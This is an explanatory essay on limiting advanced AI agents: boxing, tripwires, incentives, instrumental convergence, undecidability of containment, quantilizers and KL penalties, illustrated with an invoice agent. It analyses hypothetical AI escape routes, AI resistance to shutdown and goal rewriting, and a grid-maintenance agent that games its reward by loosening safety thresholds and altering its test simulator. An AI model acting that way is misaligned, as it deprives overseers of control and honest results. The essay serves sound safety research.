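# Limiting the power and capabilities of advanced AI agents

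## What it means to limit an AI agent's power

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually with software tools such as a browser, an email account or a database. Developers can make such a system safer in two broad ways. Alignment research tries to give the agent the goals its designers intend. Limiting the agent's power means restricting what it can do, or how hard it pushes toward its goal, so that a mistake in the goals does less damage. A developer can do both at once, but the limits have to hold even if alignment fails to produce the intended goals.

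Suppose a company uses an agent to process its invoices. The agent reads the incoming mail, matches each invoice to a purchase order, writes to the supplier when the figures disagree, and sends payments through the company's bank. Its designers want suppliers to get the right amount on time, but they train the agent on the share of invoices it closes within thirty days without a complaint, because they can measure that. A measurable substitute for the intended goal is called a proxy objective. This one already differs from the goal, because an agent can close an invoice quickly by paying it unchecked, and a supplier who is paid twice may not complain.

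### Capability, power and limits

Capability is what a system can do if it tries. The language model inside the invoice agent can probably do many things unrelated to invoices, such as write software or draft a persuasive letter. Power is the range of outcomes the agent could bring about, given its capability, access and resources. With read-only access to the ledger, the worst the agent can do directly is file a wrong report. With authority to pay up to €500 at a time, it could lose the company money slowly. With the finance director's credentials, it could empty the account within hours. The agent's power differs greatly across these cases, even though the model and its capability are the same.

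An agent's power can also grow while its access stays the same. If the company replaces the model with a more capable one, the new model may find that any user can edit bank details in the supplier database, or that the shared mailbox receives password-reset messages. Researchers have proposed formal measures of power, but the informal notion is enough to discuss the invoice agent.

A limit is any restriction on what an agent can do or on how far it pushes toward its goal. Limits can be built into the agent's objective, training or knowledge, or imposed externally through software, hardware, institutions or law. For example, the company builds in a limit when it trains its agent to leave disputed invoices alone. If the bank refuses any transfer above €10,000 without a manager's signature, that external limit lowers the agent's power without changing its capability.

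### Why almost any goal can favour more power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that an agent can cause trouble even if its goal is as modest as paying invoices, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argues that almost any level of it can be combined with almost any final goal. He allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a very simple system that might be unable to hold a very complicated goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is right, we can't infer from an agent's intelligence that its goals are sensible.

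His companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Continued operation is the clearest case. An agent whose goal extends some way into the future can act later to make success more likely, if it is still running. If a technician switches off the invoice agent on Thursday, for example, Friday's invoices go unpaid. The agent therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.

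Bostrom makes a similar argument about changing an agent's goal. If someone rewrites the goal tonight, the agent will not work toward the old goal tomorrow, so the old goal gives the agent a reason to avoid the rewrite.

The same reasoning applies to resources and access. More computing time would let the invoice agent check more invoices. Wider bank permissions would let it proceed without waiting for an absent manager, and administrator rights would let it delete the approval step altogether. An agent that schedules deliveries or runs laboratory experiments would benefit from much the same things. The approval step is the troubling case because limits are often obstacles to an agent's goal. When they are, the agent's reason for seeking more access is also a reason to remove the limit.

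None of this requires the agent to feel anything. Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008 and wrote of "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drives" is misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. He observes that people don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although most have good reason to do it.

The strength of this pressure depends on the case. An agent whose only task is to clear one batch by five o'clock gains nothing from still running at six. Even when there is an advantage, the agent has to recognise it, which Bostrom expects more often of intelligent agents than of simple ones, and the advantage has to outweigh the drawbacks of pursuing it. He also allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. His main case is a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any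 human. The argument is therefore a reason to be suspicious of ordinary agents, but it includes no estimate of how often they will behave this way.

Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 13* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who thought it unclear how being unalterable would benefit an AI and highly improbable that engineers would program an AI so that nobody could alter it. Bostrom's point about rewritten goals answers the first doubt fairly directly, since an unalterable AI would keep pursuing its present goal. Kelly's second doubt is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only deliberate design. If the convergence thesis is right, a system could resist change even if its engineers did not design it to.

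### Controlling capability and selecting motives

Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses remedies in its ninth chapter, which is about the control problem. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), describes this as the problem engineers face when they create a superintelligence or, more exactly, its precursor. It resembles the old problem of a sponsor who needs an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes. The sponsor can watch how the employee behaves, but Bostrom thinks developers cannot rely on watching an AI, because a system with bad goals may have good reason to behave well while it is being watched.

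Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control and motivation selection. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* describes the first as restricting what the AI can do and the second as restricting what it wants to do. Danaher treats capability control as a limit that holds whatever the AI's motivations are, which is its appeal, although Bostrom gave it only a supporting role. Grace lists four kinds of capability control.

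Boxing minimizes interaction between the AI and the outside world. The invoice agent might run on an isolated machine and produce a payment file, which a clerk then carries to the bank. But an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions, such as the clerk reading what the agent writes, are hard to eliminate.

Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goal, as punishment and reputation do for people. Designers could reward the AI for good work, perhaps using cryptography to stop it from taking the reward without doing the work. They could also make it discount future rewards so steeply that a long scheme is never worth the short-term risk of detection. Another variant, anthropic capture, relies on the AI suspecting that it is in a simulation and behaving as it expects the simulators to reward. Incentives fit awkwardly under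 capability control because they leave the AI's abilities unchanged and instead change which actions serve its goals. Designers therefore need some idea of what those goals are.

Stunting weakens the AI itself, by limiting its faculties or the information it receives. The company could use a model that knows bookkeeping but very little about computer networks. Grace notes that it may be hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while leaving it useful, and that a strong system may work out a great deal from very little information.

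Tripwires are tests, possibly run without the system's knowledge, that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary. They can check its behaviour, abilities or internal content. Designers can combine them with a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that only a badly motivated system would take. The company might plant a fake supplier record with editable bank details and stop the agent as soon as it edits them.

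*Superintelligence 14*, Grace's next instalment, covers four kinds of motivation selection. Designers can write down the AI's values directly, give it a procedure for working out what its values should be, or start with a creature whose motives are already decent and make it smarter. The fourth kind, domesticity, gives the AI goals that limit what it wants to interfere with. The standard example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

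Domesticity shows that Bostrom's division does not settle where every limit belongs. Suppose the invoice agent's objective is to clear this week's batch, with a penalty for any change outside the ledger. In Bostrom's scheme this is motivation selection, because it works through what the agent is trying to achieve. But it also limits the agent, since the designers are only trying to keep it from reaching beyond a small part of the world, not to specify everything the company values. Grace suggests that this makes the specification easier, because it has to cover less of the world, and that domesticity could go well with physical containment, leaving the AI both unable to escape and uninterested in escaping.

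A limit in the objective therefore requires less of its designers than full alignment does, but unlike a locked door, it may fail if training instils the wrong objective. One reader in Grace's group was surprised that Bostrom thought domesticity easier than specifying values, since he had warned that even the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could lead an AI to cover the universe in computing equipment. A small goal does not by itself limit how much an AI will do to achieve it. The distinction between built-in and external limits handles these cases better because it depends only on where the restriction sits, whether it works on ability or on motive.

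### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Another way to think about limits is to separate a system's autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). Systems that are strong in all three are the hardest to align or control. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but does not act on its own. A robotic lawn mower acts on its own but can only mow. Neither is difficult to control. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would combine autonomy with intelligence, but it would still pose a negligible risk of slipping out of human control because it would have no skill outside driving.

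The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives working definitions in *Compute accounting technical details*, a set of appendices to an essay that argues against building such systems. Strong generality means that the model can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a real ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the model does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the model is general. Strong autonomy means working without significant human oversight on many-step tasks or complex actions that matter in the real world.

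Aguirre's definition of autonomy also covers any system that someone could easily adapt to act autonomously. A chat model with no tools already counts as strongly autonomous if a short program could connect it to a mailbox and a bank. He classifies GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as general but not strong in either autonomy or intelligence, though this may not apply to its successors.

Each property suggests its own kind of limit. The company can lower the invoice agent's autonomy by having it prepare payments for a clerk to release. It can narrow the agent's generality by choosing a model without skills that bookkeeping doesn't need, such as breaking into computer networks. It can also use a less intelligent model, since matching invoices to orders seldom requires the best one available. A system that lacks one of the three properties can still do harm. Aguirre illustrates this by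 comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw is a tool and, unlike the tiger, is not dangerous by nature, but that does not make it safe.

### When a limit is robust

A robust limit holds even when the agent's goals are wrong, when the agent becomes more capable, and when someone tries to remove the limit. A limit can hold up well under one of these conditions and badly under another, as the bank's €10,000 rule shows.

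A bank rule that blocks unsigned transfers above €10,000 still mostly works when an agent has the wrong goals, because the bank applies it whatever the agent is trying to achieve. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than €10,000 is much weaker, because it works only if the agent follows instructions, and training may have failed to make it do so.

A more capable agent poses a greater threat because it may get around a limit in ways the designers did not foresee. It might split a €90,000 payment into ten, or write a note that convinces the manager to sign, even though the limit itself has not changed. A limit that suits one model may therefore not suit the next, and a good record with the current agent is only partial evidence about future ones.

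Several parties might try to remove the rule. The agent might change the setting if it has access. A thief might take control of the agent with a forged invoice that contains hidden instructions, and then try to remove the rule. Or the finance department, tired of losing early-payment discounts while it waits for signatures, might ask the bank to raise the ceiling. The people on this list are easy to forget. A political scientist who commented on Grace's guide complained that writers on the subject say "we" as though all developers were on the same side and equally careful, when this isn't true of rival states or even of rival agencies within one country.

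Even the simplest limit, the off switch, is robust only to a degree that depends on what the agent can reach and whether the people in charge would use it. The reviewer Brian Clegg, whom Grace also quotes, felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. Cutting the power works regardless of the agent's goals. But software can make exact duplicates of itself, as Bostrom points out, so an agent able to copy itself elsewhere could lose one machine and still pursue its goal. Operators will also hesitate over a shutdown that blacks out a city.

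There are five ways to limit an AI agent's power. Its objective can restrain how hard it pursues its goal or penalize it for large effects on the world. Developers can leave deliberate gaps in the agent's knowledge by filtering the training data or trying to erase what the model has learned. They can also build a system that predicts or answers questions but does not act. The operator can restrict which accounts, tools and networks the agent can reach. Finally, the law can limit how much compute developers use, as in Aguirre's proposed ban on models that exceed 10^27 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use.

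## The view that limits are only a stopgap

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists many ways to limit an AI, but he calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". He argues that unless developers plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will eventually have to give it acceptable motives, and limits give them time to learn how. *The Central Argument Map*, a university seminar's diagram of the book's reasoning, includes the need for value-based control as a step.

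Bostrom has also put the point more strongly. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that limits could be useful early in development, but that we can't expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". The two statements are consistent if "temporary" means a stage of development rather than a number of years. A limit might hold while the system is weaker than the people controlling it, then fail soon after it overtakes them.

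### Routes the keepers did not foresee

Designers can only block the routes they have thought of. Bostrom points out that a computer with no robotic arms and no network connection might still affect things outside its room, because it could produce radio waves just by running computations that move electrons around its circuits in particular patterns. A metal cage would block the waves, but a designer would have to notice the problem before building one, and would have no way of knowing what other routes remained.

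Bostrom makes a similar argument about withholding information. A superintelligence given only facts about peptide chemistry might infer a good deal from the choice of facts about the state of human science, the instruments that chemists use and the societies that built them. Information also leaks out of a sealed system as soon as anyone studies it, since the observer can learn something from its power consumption and memory use. If the system expects engineers to examine it, it could malfunction in whatever way makes them most likely to switch it back on.

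A confined AI might also escape through the people who talk to it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that over several such years the prisoner could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that happened to set him free.

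Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since around 2000, compares containing a smarter AI to playing chess against a grandmaster. A weak player can't predict which moves will beat him, or he would be a grandmaster too, but he can be confident that he will lose. On this view, people who can't think of a way for an AI to escape shouldn't conclude that it is contained, because they should expect to miss an escape route even if one exists.

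Yudkowsky also tried a version of this with people in his AI-box experiment of 2002, in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper, over a text link, to release him. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites the experiment as showing that a system which only answers open-ended questions could still manipulate the people asking them. I would not conclude much from a role-playing game in which the gatekeeper had nothing real to lose, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

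The chess comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces, but limits are meant to make the starting positions unequal. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can still beat a beginner, but one who starts with only a king can't win, however good he is. The disagreement is therefore partly about which of these players a confined AI resembles, and that depends on its access as well as its intelligence.

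Bostrom doubts that rewards would work much better than confinement, and one of his examples helps to show why. In this scheme, the AI values secret number sequences, or tokens, which the project hands out while the AI cooperates. The first token provides 99% of all the utility the AI could get, the second provides 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose the AI has a better than 99% chance of receiving the next token if it cooperates and at most a 98% chance if it rebels, and that the project destroys all the tokens after a failed rebellion. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum utility, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if a successful rebel gets everything.

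So the AI cooperates, but the guaranteed margin is one part in ten thousand. Its cooperation also depends on trusting the operator to deliver the reward. Bostrom notes that the operator might change his mind, raise the standard or become incapacitated. If the AI puts the combined risk at a few per cent, it may prefer to rebel.

The people running an AI can also defeat a limit without any help from the AI. Bostrom observes that a tripwire does no good if impatient managers simply restart the system after it goes off. Grace argues in *Superintelligence 13* that a less careful developer's unconstrained AI may also overtake a controlled one, because boxes, weakened systems and tripwires seem to stall a superintelligence without providing a safe way to use it fully. She compares such limits to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better.

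### Safe enough or useful enough

A boxed AI has to affect the outside world to be useful, so every useful output is also a possible way to escape. Stunting, or deliberately weakening the AI, involves a similar tradeoff. Bostrom argues that if designers weaken the AI too little, it may find a way to make itself more intelligent, but if they weaken it too much, they will have only ordinary software, and someone else will build the dangerous system a little later.

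Designers can choose points between these extremes. They could limit the AI to plain text, which rules out emotive sounds and images, or to yes-or-no answers. If the invoice agent could only answer yes or no, it could still tell a clerk whether an invoice matches its purchase order, but it could not write to the supplier to sort out a disagreement. The company might accept this loss, because most of the value lies in the matching.

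The dilemma is much worse for open-ended work. Alfonseca and colleagues expect people to want superintelligent machines for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and think these machines will need powerful sensors and information about the state of the world. A proposed treatment for a new disease can't be reduced to one bit. Somebody has to read the proposal, make the treatment and give it to patients, possibly without understanding why it works.

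This makes the dilemma a matter of degree. Some tasks may allow a wide range of designs that are both safe and useful, and others may allow none. Bostrom's argument is about superintelligence, where he has reason to expect a narrow range, but that doesn't mean the range is narrow for an agent that processes invoices.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a keeper cannot avoid all this by checking in advance whether the AI's actions will cause harm, because no such check can work in every case. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

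Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. The keeper needs a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and returns TRUE exactly when running R on D would harm people. The keeper would block those runs and allow the rest.

Now suppose that someone has written Harm. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things in order. It runs T on I, and then it carries out an action that is certain to harm people. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, because it is a sealed computation. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. Therefore:

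Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone with a working Harm function could solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm. Since Turing proved that nobody can solve the halting problem in general, no such function can exist. To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could simulate any program and could harm people.

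The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is completely predictable, and engineers have formally verified that an operating system does what its specification requires.

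Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence would be too general to restrict in this way. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary either, so even a system that surpassed humans at every task they routinely face might not need to run such programs. This seems right to me as an answer to the theorem, although engineers would still have to build the restricted system. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but far too complicated to predict in practice.

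Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote their paper, nobody had determined the best such program with only five internal states, and they reasonably assumed that a superintelligence would be harder to analyse. Mathematicians have since solved the five-state case with enough work, even though no general method exists for busy beavers of every size.

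The theorem also sets a stricter standard than most real limits have to meet. Under the paper's definition, the keeper must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A keeper who refuses whenever he is unsure doesn't meet this definition but may still be perfectly safe. His refusals make the agent less useful, which brings back the dilemma of confinement, but they don't make safety impossible. Similarly, the bank that blocks unsigned transfers above €10,000 only has to read the amount on each transfer, not predict what the invoice agent will do next week. Smaller payments can still do damage, but the bank can enforce its rule without solving the halting problem.

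The theorem also does not favour alignment over limits. It rests on a result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which applies to any non-trivial property of what programs do. No general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program will always act as its designers intend, or whether it will harm people. If undecidability ruled out containment, it would also rule out verified alignment. Alfonseca and colleagues draw the more modest practical conclusion that any check on whether a machine is harmful will have an error rate above zero, though perhaps an arbitrarily small one.

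### What a temporary limit is worth

Suppose an agent does serious harm only if its goals are wrong and its limits also fail. If there is a 30% chance that its goals are wrong, and a 20% chance that the limits fail against an agent with wrong goals, the chance of harm is 30% times 20%, or 6%. On the stopgap view, the chance that the limits fail climbs toward 100% as the agent becomes more capable, so the chance of harm approaches 30% and only better alignment can lower it.

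That is a good reason to work on alignment, but also to use limits while the second number is low. A limit only has to hold against the system it is attached to, for as long as that system is in use. Bostrom agrees that limits could help during development, for instance by slowing an AI's gains in ability so that its designers can test it at several levels. He also notes that physical confinement is easy to implement, works with many kinds of AI and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, though it might encourage a false sense of security.

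Alignment may also fail, and Bostrom gives some of the best reasons to think so. An AI that is too simple may be unable to represent anything as complicated as human values, and one that is already superintelligent may resist attempts to change its goals. Its designers therefore have to instil the right values after it can represent them but before it can resist. Even if limits will eventually fail, it doesn't follow that alignment will be ready to replace them.

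*Superintelligence 20*, a later instalment of the same reading group, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom exaggerates this difficulty. Davis argues that an AI able to manipulate people would need to understand what they consider moral, and he finds it hard to see why engineers couldn't then get it to follow that morality. He suggests choosing a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One reader replied that if books define who those people are, the AI could rewrite the books. A more fundamental objection is that, if the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could understand morality without caring about it. But Davis may be right that understanding makes the problem easier, in which case limits would be needed for fewer years and a stopgap would be more useful.

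Limited systems might also help shorten the wait. Grace suggests that her comparison with slowing research may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an aligned one if people interacted with it in the right way, or could at least help them reach a more stable situation. This works only if the AI becomes able to help with alignment before it becomes able to defeat its limits. I don't think we can infer which will come first from either Bostrom's argument or the undecidability theorem.

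### What the view predicts

If the stopgap view is right, we would expect more capable agents to get around the same limit more often, at least when it blocks their goals. They would use routes the designers had not anticipated, and each fix would last for a shorter time or work only against weaker models. Human gatekeepers would become less reliable as the systems became more persuasive, and developers would loosen limits when confinement made their products less useful.

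An escape is stronger evidence that limits are only a stopgap to the extent that competent operators could not have closed the route beforehand. If an operator leaves a network port open by mistake, a fairly weak agent may escape through it, but closing the port may solve the problem for good, so the escape would be weak evidence. The same test applies to real failures, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated.

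A limit would be evidence against this view if it held through several generations of more capable models without a redesign, while skilled testers gave the models strong incentives to break it and the models kept doing useful work. Bostrom could correctly reply that none of those models was a superintelligence, but the longer the limit held under these conditions, the less reason there would be to assume that the next model would break it.

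## The view that an agent must be kept from optimising too hard

Some proposals limit how hard an agent searches for plans, whereas boxes and tripwires are meant to stop it from carrying out a plan it has already found. The reasoning is that a slightly wrong goal does little harm if the agent is bad at pursuing it. When the invoice agent chooses only among ordinary ways of handling invoices, closing more of them without a complaint usually means better work. A much harder search might lead it to pay every invoice twice to avoid complaints.

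### Harm through competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. A true reward function r* expresses a designer's preferences over outcomes as numbers between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent receives a proxy reward function r̂. The agent knows the probability of every outcome under each policy, or complete way of behaving, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call both objectives consequentialist because they score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. Training an agent to imitate people is different because it scores the agent's actions.

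An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. Marklund and colleagues call the best expected true reward from such a policy the contemporary value, V₀, because it is roughly what the designer has before deploying any AI.

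The other kind of ignorance is an uninformed goal. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximises the output of an untrained network that assigns arbitrary scores to its camera images. It would rearrange whatever it could reach until the images scored highly, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. The primordial value is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed goal.

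A toy example shows why the second value can be so much lower. Suppose 90% of policies lead to a tolerable outcome, because most ways of behaving achieve nothing in particular, but only one possible outcome in a million is tolerable. An agent that picks a policy at random is then safe 90% of the time, while one that picks an outcome at random and steers the world toward it is safe one time in a million.

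Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as expected performance below a safety threshold, V†, which ranges from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to V₀. At the highest threshold, an agent that leaves its designer slightly worse off than having no AI would count as catastrophic, so how alarming the results are depends on the threshold chosen.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people continue to run the grid. Random actions are also unlikely to do much damage, since getting a change accepted into the code takes some skill. Now suppose the utility company rewards the agent for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A competent agent can reduce the count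 by loosening the thresholds, and can keep passing the tests by modifying the simulator. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund and colleagues accept that the company could patch the reward after noticing this, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

### How much would the designer have to specify?

Designers can define a proxy with code, human ratings or a written constitution, but in each case they supply a finite amount of information. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum, in bits, for any proxy that keeps a fully capable agent at or above the safety threshold:

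bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. The number b is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. D(V† ‖ b) is V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)), which grows as b approaches zero.

The D term roughly corresponds to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. That outcome may be impossible, so the designer also needs a list of alternatives. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable by the agent, the list needs about a million entries, which explains the factor 1/p.

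The formula does not guarantee a large total. With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large number because they treat an outcome as a complete record of what the agent will observe, including every prompt, data file and log. They suggest that one such record might take terabytes to specify, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of these records.

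This version assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. But similar outcomes are often about equally good, so a second theorem covers an agent that generalises perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. In this theorem, p is the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could still be in the millions or billions. But their argument assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

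That last assumption is doubtful. No agent could guarantee a particular minute-by-minute history of the grid, but a competent one could almost always produce some history in which the lights stay on. If the designer could mark all of these histories as safe, p would be close to one and the bound would shrink to the D term. Marklund and colleagues could reply that some of them are bad because the thresholds are dangerously loose and the grid survives by luck. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can describe a broad target that is reliably acceptable, which the theorem doesn't settle.

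### Does the result cover current systems?

The model also assumes that the objective stays fixed. A real utility company could notice the loosened thresholds and change the reward. Marklund and colleagues consider continual learning of human preferences a possible remedy, because the designer could respond to what the agent does and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. This depends on somebody noticing the problem in time and on the agent accepting the correction. The agent would have a reason to refuse, according to Bostrom's argument about rewritten goals.

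A real agent also doesn't know its environment completely. It might never find the extreme plan, or it might find it and carry it out badly. The second possibility is a problem for the claim that danger comes from competence. Even if an agent that acts randomly is harmless, a half-competent one could still black out a city by mistakenly loosening the thresholds.

Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This is plausible of the objectives themselves, since developers specify them with finite data. But the theorem also requires an agent that maximises the objective. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, and Marklund and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a frozen system is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while in use. It might still behave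 as if it were, a possibility they leave to future work. The result is a good reason to worry about much stronger optimisers, but it doesn't estimate how close current agents are to the dangerous region.

Their remedy is to constrain the agent. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, it chooses a probability distribution over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the uninformed policies)

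At λ = 0 the agent acts like an uninformed policy, and as λ grows it approaches a full maximiser. Goldilocks' Law is the theorem that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than V₀. It requires only that the uninformed policies differ in how good they really are. If full optimisation would be catastrophic, this constrained agent does better than both extremes.

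This is only an existence proof. Marklund and colleagues construct a suitable proxy by adding random noise to a scaled-down copy of r*, and show that true performance rises as λ first moves above zero. The improvement could be tiny, and the proof does not cover a proxy with systematic errors, such as an outage count that falls whenever somebody loosens a threshold. It also does not help a designer find the right λ.

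### Settling for a good enough action

The simplest way to optimise less is to satisfice, which means accepting any plan that scores above some bar. The company could tell its agent to close 95% of invoices on time and stop there. But this rule doesn't restrict which acceptable plan the agent picks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) raises the possibility that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that could also clear the bar. Researchers have continued to develop satisficing, for instance in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024).

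The announcement was for a paper in which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base policy, a known way of behaving whose risks people already accept. For the invoice agent, this could be how the company's clerks handle invoices. The agent ranks the actions a clerk might take by their expected score and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the clerk's behaviour. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to how often a clerk would choose it.

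If q = 0.01, the agent picks each surviving action 100 times as often as a clerk would, and never picks the rest. The closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows this directly, because no action can receive more than its base probability divided by q. So for any harm counted as a cost of zero or more, whether or not the designers thought of it:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base policy

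If a clerk's action has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's action with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. Over 1,000 actions, the total risk is at most about 10%. That is high for a real disaster, but it is a worst case, which assumes that every dangerous action is among the best-scoring 1%.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked the apples, but a strong enough search for some unusual property might find only bad ones.

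The calculation over 1,000 actions holds only if the base risk stays at one in a million in every situation the agent reaches. It can greatly understate the risk when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose emptying the account takes three steps and a clerk takes each of them 1% of the time, so that a clerk would take all three about once in a million attempts. If each step is in the top-scoring 1% when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer that chooses one action at a time could take all three every time.

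The designers can avoid this by applying q to the whole sequence, which would keep the risk below 100 times the clerk's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Applying q to the whole sequence makes the agent less useful, however. With q = 0.01 for a full day's work, the agent can only do about as well as a clerk's best day in a hundred. The factor of 100 also limits unusual successes, so if a clerk would solve some problem once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer solves it at most once in ten million.

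The bound also depends on how good the base policy is. *When to use quantilization* assumes that people may forget to include some failures in the reward, but not the ones they often commit themselves. If clerks regularly make a harmful mistake that the score doesn't penalise, the agent may make it far more often. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from. How to choose the cutoff is also unclear. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), ask when an agent could adapt its own threshold as it learns, but leave the question open.

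A quantilizer does well if the agent's goal is wrong, because the bound covers harms that the goal omits. The bound also holds as the agent gets better at ranking actions, provided the ranking can't change the base policy. But it offers little protection against an impatient operator, who could make the agent more effective by lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would allow 100 times as much harm.

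### The penalty in language-model training

Developers of language models already use a looser version of this idea. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to act in ways that earn more reward. The reward often comes from a second network that has learned to predict human ratings. To keep the model from exploiting errors in this network, developers charge it for moving away from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as

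maximise E[U(π)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π is the new policy, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

This measures how much more likely P's choices are under P than under Q, averaged over those choices. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes each of its possible actions 100 times as likely as the base policy does, so its divergence from the base policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

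A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become than under the base distribution, while a KL penalty depends only on the average increase. A policy can therefore make one rare action a million times as likely with little penalty, if the action remains rare enough.

Kwa and colleagues show that this matters when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the base policy earns a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy that earned rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its answers would raise the average reward by at least about 10 while diverging from the base policy by about 0.08 nats. One that earned rewards above a million in one answer out of 100,000 would also raise the average by at least about 10, but would diverge by only 0.00015 nats.

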